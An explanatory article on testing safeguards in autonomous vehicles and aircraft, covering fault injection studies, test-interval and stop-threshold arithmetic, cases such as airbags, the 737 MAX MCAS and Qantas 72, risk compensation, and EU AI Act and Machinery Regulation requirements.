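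Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants US crash reports to record whether the car had left its domain, whether a relevant system had failed, whether the car had begun a fallback and whether remote staff were involved. It also wants companies to report how many miles their cars drive themselves. Without that figure, a regulator can't tell whether a fleet with twice as many crashes is more dangerous or drives twice as far.

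## Testing the safeguards and counting the harm they cause

Developers have to test safeguards deliberately, because accident reports arrive only after people have been hurt, and many safeguards act so rarely that a fleet could run for years without anyone learning whether they work. Such testing is awkward because a secondary safeguard is meant for conditions that nobody foresaw, but a test engineer has to choose the conditions. The tests must also check for spurious interventions, in which a safeguard acts when there is no danger, because some of these have killed people.

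### Testing for the unforeseen

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose to see how a system responds. Engineers usually start with simulated faults and move on to physical ones once they have a prototype, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025). They might delay a camera's images, flip bits in the computer's memory or unplug a sensor.

If designers know which faults are coming, they will tend to build a detector for each one, and the test will mostly measure how well they prepared for the list. A few rules bring it closer to a real surprise:

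- **Keep the faults secret.** A separate team chooses them. Once the designers have seen a fault, it joins the ordinary tests and a new one takes its place.
- **Remove whole parts.** Unplugging the lidar covers every cause of losing it, including causes that nobody has thought of.
- **Start with control already lost.** Testers can release a drone in a spin, or set a robot moving at 2 m/s one metre from a padded wall. They don't need to explain how it got there.
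- **Score the harm.** The result should be an impact speed, a closest distance or the minutes a road stayed blocked. A monitor that misidentifies a fault but stops the robot has passed.

Counting a monitor's detections or interventions can make it look useful even when it doesn't help a car complete more missions. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty instructions, such as a route through a restricted area, and ran it 108 times with each of several monitors. Without a monitor, the car completed 44 per cent of its missions. One monitor had a detection rate of 41 per cent, but the success rate stayed at 44 per cent because it often acted too late. With another, which intervened about 50 times per run, the car completed only 40 per cent of its missions.

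Tsai and Hariri's own monitor checks whether the mission will still be possible before it lets an instruction through. It raised the success rate to 73 per cent with about five interventions per run. But they designed the monitor and the faults together, so the monitor might do worse against faults that someone else chose.

To measure what a safeguard adds, testers can run each scenario four ways:

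| | Safeguard off | Safeguard on |
|---|---|---|
| **No fault** | Normal performance | Shows the harm from needless interventions |
| **Fault injected** | Shows the harm without protection | Shows the harm that remains |

Testers can easily forget the top right-hand cell, because nothing is supposed to happen there.

### What fault injection has found

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car that had to cross a junction without traffic lights while other vehicles drove across its path. They corrupted the information passing from the car's perception software to its control software instead of simulating the faults that might corrupt it, so one test could represent a dirty lens, a loose cable or a badly trained network.

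Across 9,661 runs with corrupted information and 8,695 without, corruption multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09, from a baseline of about 1 in 100. It also cut the average closest distance to another vehicle from 8.6 m to 7.0 m.

| Injected error | Collision odds, compared with baseline | Loss of closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Real vehicles missing | 5.20 times | 1.42 m |
| Part of the view blocked | 4.92 times | 1.85 m |
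| Directions wrong by a fixed angle | 2.52 times | 1.72 m |
| Vehicles that don't exist | 2.23 times | 1.60 m |
| Information late | 1.81 times | 1.11 m |
| Positions shifted | 1.46 times (could be chance) | 1.52 m |

Failing to detect a real vehicle was the most dangerous error, but detecting one that wasn't there also more than doubled the odds of a collision. Counting only collisions would have hidden some of the danger, because when errors occurred 1 per cent of the time, the car passed 1.6 m closer to other vehicles even though the odds of a collision did not clearly change.

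The averages also combine very different results. A 25-degree error to the right multiplied the odds by seven, while the same error to the left had no clear effect, probably because of the direction of the traffic. The experiment covered one junction and a deliberately simple controller, so these ratios shouldn't be applied to a real robotaxi. They do suggest that testers need to vary the scene as well as the fault.

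Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested Baidu's Apollo driving software, which combines data from cameras and lidar. They ran each scenario with and without a fault and counted only the safety violations that the fault introduced, including blocking other traffic. Misaligning a camera caused fewer than one violation per 100 scenarios on average, while tilting the lidar caused 95. Apollo could largely use the lidar to correct for a misaligned camera, but it could not use the cameras to correct for a tilted lidar.

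Strong light caused a common-cause failure by overwhelming both kinds of sensor at once. Colour errors were subtler. A reddish tint made Apollo stop at green lights, and a yellowish one made it drive through yellow lights. On a real car, Tian and colleagues reproduced more than 60 per cent of the violations they had found in simulation. This is good support for the simulation, but a sizeable share of the violations may not occur on a road.

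A compromise is to run the software on the car's own type of computer while simulating the streets. Using this method, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, report how often a car completed three manoeuvres when some of its camera images went missing:

| Images lost | Sharp turn | Following a vehicle | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 5 per cent | 96% | 98% | 74% |
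| 10 per cent | 89% | 94% | 55% |

A monitor could use results like these to forbid overtaking long before conditions require stopping the car. Yuan and Kurdahi also trained a language model to write such tests, which they estimate cuts preparation time by a factor of 72. At 10 per cent loss, the success rate was 62 per cent on the generated overtaking tests and 55 per cent on the hand-made ones, so the generated tests were slightly too easy. The model can add tests quickly, but they are not yet a replacement for the hand-made ones.

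### How often to test

A safeguard can also break silently after it has passed every test. A relay sticks or a parachute's firing circuit corrodes, and nobody knows until the moment of need. Suppose hidden failures occur at a rate λ, and a technician tests the safeguard every T hours and repairs any fault. A failure then goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, so:

share of time unavailable ≈ λ × T / 2

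For a safeguard with one hidden failure per 100,000 hours:

| Test interval | Hours | Unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 8,760 | 4.4% |
| Monthly | 730 | 0.37% |
| Weekly | 168 | 0.084% |
| Daily | 24 | 0.012% |

If a fleet needs this safeguard 1,000 times a year, the safeguard will fail about 44 times with yearly testing and about 4 times with monthly testing. Few design changes would reduce failures twelvefold so cheaply. The timing of tests also matters when a safeguard has two independent channels. If both get their yearly test on the same day, both are broken at once about 0.26 per cent of the time. Testing them six months apart reduces this to 0.16 per cent.

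The formula applies only if a test finds every fault. Suppose the monthly test misses a tenth of them because it confirms that the brake receives a signal but not that the pads grip. Over a ten-year life, the missed faults accumulate and make the safeguard unavailable 4.4 per cent of the time on average. Faults that the test does catch raise the total to 4.7 per cent, which is worse than with a perfect test once a year. An occasional full test, such as firing the parachute, is therefore worth the expense.

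Testing can also leave a safeguard disabled. If technicians leave it switched off after one test in 1,000, and nobody notices until the next test, this adds 0.1 percentage points to the share of time it is unavailable, however often they test. With daily testing, the safeguard is then unavailable 0.11 per cent of the time instead of 0.012 per cent.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to design errors, which are present from the start. A test that missed one will miss it again if repeated. For software, it makes more sense to test after every update and to inject new faults.

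### When should a safeguard act?

A sensitive trigger misses fewer dangers but causes more needless interventions. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, B the harm that a needed stop averts, and C the harm that a needless stop causes. Stopping does more good than harm on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which gives:

stop if p > C / (B + C)

If a needless hard stop causes 1 unit of harm and a needed one averts 50, stopping reduces expected harm when the probability that the stop is needed exceeds 1/51, or about 2 per cent. At that threshold, about 50 stops are needless for each one that is needed, and the needed stop averts as much harm as the other 50 cause.

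Nobody knows B and C precisely, and the threshold moves a lot with them:

| Harm averted by a needed stop | Needless stop costs 0.5 | Costs 1 | Costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4% | 4.8% | 20% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.8% |

Some of this range is due more to varying circumstances than to lack of knowledge. A hard stop carries little risk on an empty road and much more with a lorry close behind, so a car that can measure the gap behind it should adjust its threshold as that gap changes.

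For the rest, the designer should average the harms before calculating the threshold. If a needed stop is equally likely to avert 10 units of harm or 90, the average is 50 and the threshold stays at 2 per cent. Averaging the thresholds for each case, 9.1 and 1.1 per cent, would give about 5 per cent, and the car would fail to stop for some dangers when it should.

The decision to stop should also account for doubt about the detector's estimate. Suppose the detector puts the chance of danger at 1 per cent, which is below the threshold for stopping. Its engineers believe this figure is right four times in five, but that in the remaining cases the scene is unfamiliar and the true chance is 10 per cent. The average is 2.8 per cent, which is above the threshold, so the car should stop. Slowing down can start earlier, at a lower chance of danger. If it causes 0.05 units of harm and prevents 10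 when the danger is real, it is worthwhile above 0.5 per cent. It also gives the sensors more time.

Uber's test car, which killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, shows how worrying too much about needless stops can make a car less safe. To avoid extreme manoeuvres after false alarms, its designers had programmed the software to delay hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency. At about 40 mph, the car travels 18 m in that second, almost as far as the 20 m or so it would need to stop if it braked at 8 m/s².

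### Safeguards that hurt people

**Airbags.** Early frontal airbags had to protect an unbelted man of average size in a severe crash, so they inflated at up to 200 mph (320 km/h). An airbag inflating that fast could kill a child or small adult sitting close to it, even in a crash they would otherwise have survived. NHTSA confirmed 296 deaths caused by airbags in the United States from 1990 to 2009: 191 children, 92 drivers and 13 adult passengers.

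NHTSA describes a two-stage remedy. A rule change let manufacturers fit weaker or smaller airbags from 1998. Between 2003 and 2006, regulators phased in a requirement that airbags either stay off for children or inflate gently. Most manufacturers chose to keep them off, using sensors that detect who is in the seat. Confirmed child deaths fell from 32 in 1998 to 2 in 2007, although parents were also moving children to the back seat.

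By official estimates, frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 American lives by 2017, far more than they took. But a single ratio of lives saved to lives lost would not show that the people killed were mostly children and the people saved were mostly adults. The new sensors could also switch off an airbag that was needed. In 2016 Nissan recalled more than 3 million cars because their sensors could mistake an adult for a child or an empty seat.

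The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. It shows how an automatic correction can be far more dangerous than the condition it corrects, although it wasn't strictly a secondary safeguard, because Boeing added it to meet rules on how the aircraft handles. Wrong readings from a single sensor set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both crashed, killing 346 people according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design.

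The US Federal Aviation Administration's review, FAA (2020), sets the faults beside Boeing's corrections:

| Fault | Correction |
|---|---|
| One bad sensor could trigger MCAS | It uses both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| It could act again five seconds after pilots countered it | It acts once per event |
| Repeated commands could add up to more than pilots could counter with the control column | A limit leaves the pilots enough control |
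| The warning that the sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display | The warning works on every aircraft |

The limit on MCAS's total effect is containment applied to the correction itself, and it helps whatever triggers the system.

After the first crash, the FAA relied on pilots to handle the fault. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had done so, and the agency concluded that an average crew could too. It ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure, but the second crash came four months later. Before the aircraft could return to service, the FAA required that safety after such a failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

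The aircraft in the Qantas 72 accident near Learmonth had three sensor units. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains that the flight computers compared all three readings and normally used two of them. If one of those two jumped away from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This filter usually worked, but it failed when one unit produced false readings 1.2 seconds apart.

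On 7 October 2008 the computers responded by pushing the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw most of the occupants without seat belts to the ceiling and injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. Airbus redesigned the way the computers process these readings. The ATSB notes that peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations in the early 1990s had not revealed the flaw, and that it had affected a flight only once in 28 million flight hours.

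Investigators never established what caused the false readings, but testers could have exposed the flaw without knowing the cause by feeding the computers bursts of false data at many different intervals. Seat belts worked as a safeguard whatever the cause, but at least 60 seated passengers weren't wearing theirs.

In October 2021 an update to Tesla's driving software made some cars brake hard needlessly. Two chips in the car's computer could lose contact as the car woke from standby, and the software then miscalculated the speed of other vehicles. Tesla switched off emergency braking in the affected cars, sent out corrected software within days and recalled 11,704 vehicles. It knew of no crashes or injuries.

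By the earlier arithmetic, switching off a safeguard can reduce total harm. If a needed stop averts 50 times the harm that a needless one causes, the safeguard does more harm than good once it makes more than 50 needless stops for each needed one.

### Does protection invite more risk?

Risk compensation is the claim that people who feel protected take more risks, which cancels some of the benefit. In 1975 the American economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety rules for new cars had not reduced road deaths at all. He thought drivers had become less careful, and that extra deaths outside cars had offset the lives saved inside them.

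A trial with Munich taxis in the 1980s supports the claim. Taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and observers posing as passengers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully.

But a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belt use reduced deaths overall, with no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered other people. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, has also greatly reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes. One plausible explanation is that drivers adapt to protection they can feel, since they notice better brakes every day but most rarely notice stability control.

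Compensation would have to be very large to cancel out a strong safeguard. If a safeguard removes 80 per cent of the harm from each dangerous event, such events would have to become five times as common to cancel out the benefit. If it removes only 20 per cent, a 25 per cent increase is enough.

A backup system may make the people around a robotaxi less careful, though it doesn't have this effect on the car's software. Pedestrians, for example, may step out more readily in front of cars they expect to stop. The American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2024 that drivers of partly automated cars learned to fit distracting activities around the system's attention warnings.

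Risk compensation is a weak reason to leave out a safeguard, but operators should check for it after adding one. They should compare speeds, weather and types of road before and after, to see whether their machines now work in harder conditions.

### What an assessor should ask for

A developer usually presents this evidence in a safety case. Hawkins and colleagues want the safety case to cover operation outside the domain separately, so that good results in normal conditions can't hide weak protection elsewhere. The developer has to support three claims: the system detects when it is leaving its domain, it has a strategy that keeps it sufficiently safe outside, and it stays safe while crossing the boundary in either direction.

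The developer must also justify each choice of test, explaining why the cases cover enough of the domain and enough rare events, and why the test site or simulator is similar enough to the real surroundings. A log records who did what, what went wrong and how it was fixed. An assessor should read the log closely, because a long test programme with no recorded problems is suspicious.

Their guidance covers a single system before deployment, so it doesn't deal with maintenance or with fleet-wide failures. An assessor needs to add questions about those:

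| Question | Useful evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does it recognise the edge of its domain? | How often and how late it did so in trials | A written list of limits |
| Does the fallback work outside the domain? | Harm measured in blind fault tests, including the failures | Tests in normal conditions |
| Will the safeguard work when needed? | Test interval, faults each test can't find, hidden failures found so far | A certificate from the factory |
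| Does it do more good than harm? | Needless interventions per 1,000 hours and their consequences | A count of successful saves |
| What could disable the whole fleet? | An exercise in which every machine needs help at once | Average demand for help |

Companies need to check the assumptions behind each other's components. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. Its supplier may guarantee the result on the assumption that clothing doesn't hide that heat. If the robot's manufacturer never passes this assumption on, the camera may fail to detect a worker in a thick winter coat, even if it had excellent test results.

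### The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and make it "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to do this. It also calls for protection against attacks such as tampering with training data.

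As adopted in 2024, the act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI used as a safety component in regulated products. In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, aircraft or ships, which have their own approval laws. In the 2026 changes, legislators also sought to reduce the overlap between the act and the Machinery Regulation, so a robot manufacturer should check which of the two governs its product.

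Under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, a fault in a control system's hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation, and learning must not take a machine beyond the limits set in its risk assessment. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. An independent body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to stop autonomous mobile machines remotely.

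The rule that protective devices must create no additional hazard applies most directly to spurious interventions. But neither law sets a maximum rate for these interventions or an interval for testing for hidden failures. An assessor has to get both figures, and the reasoning behind them, from the manufacturer.
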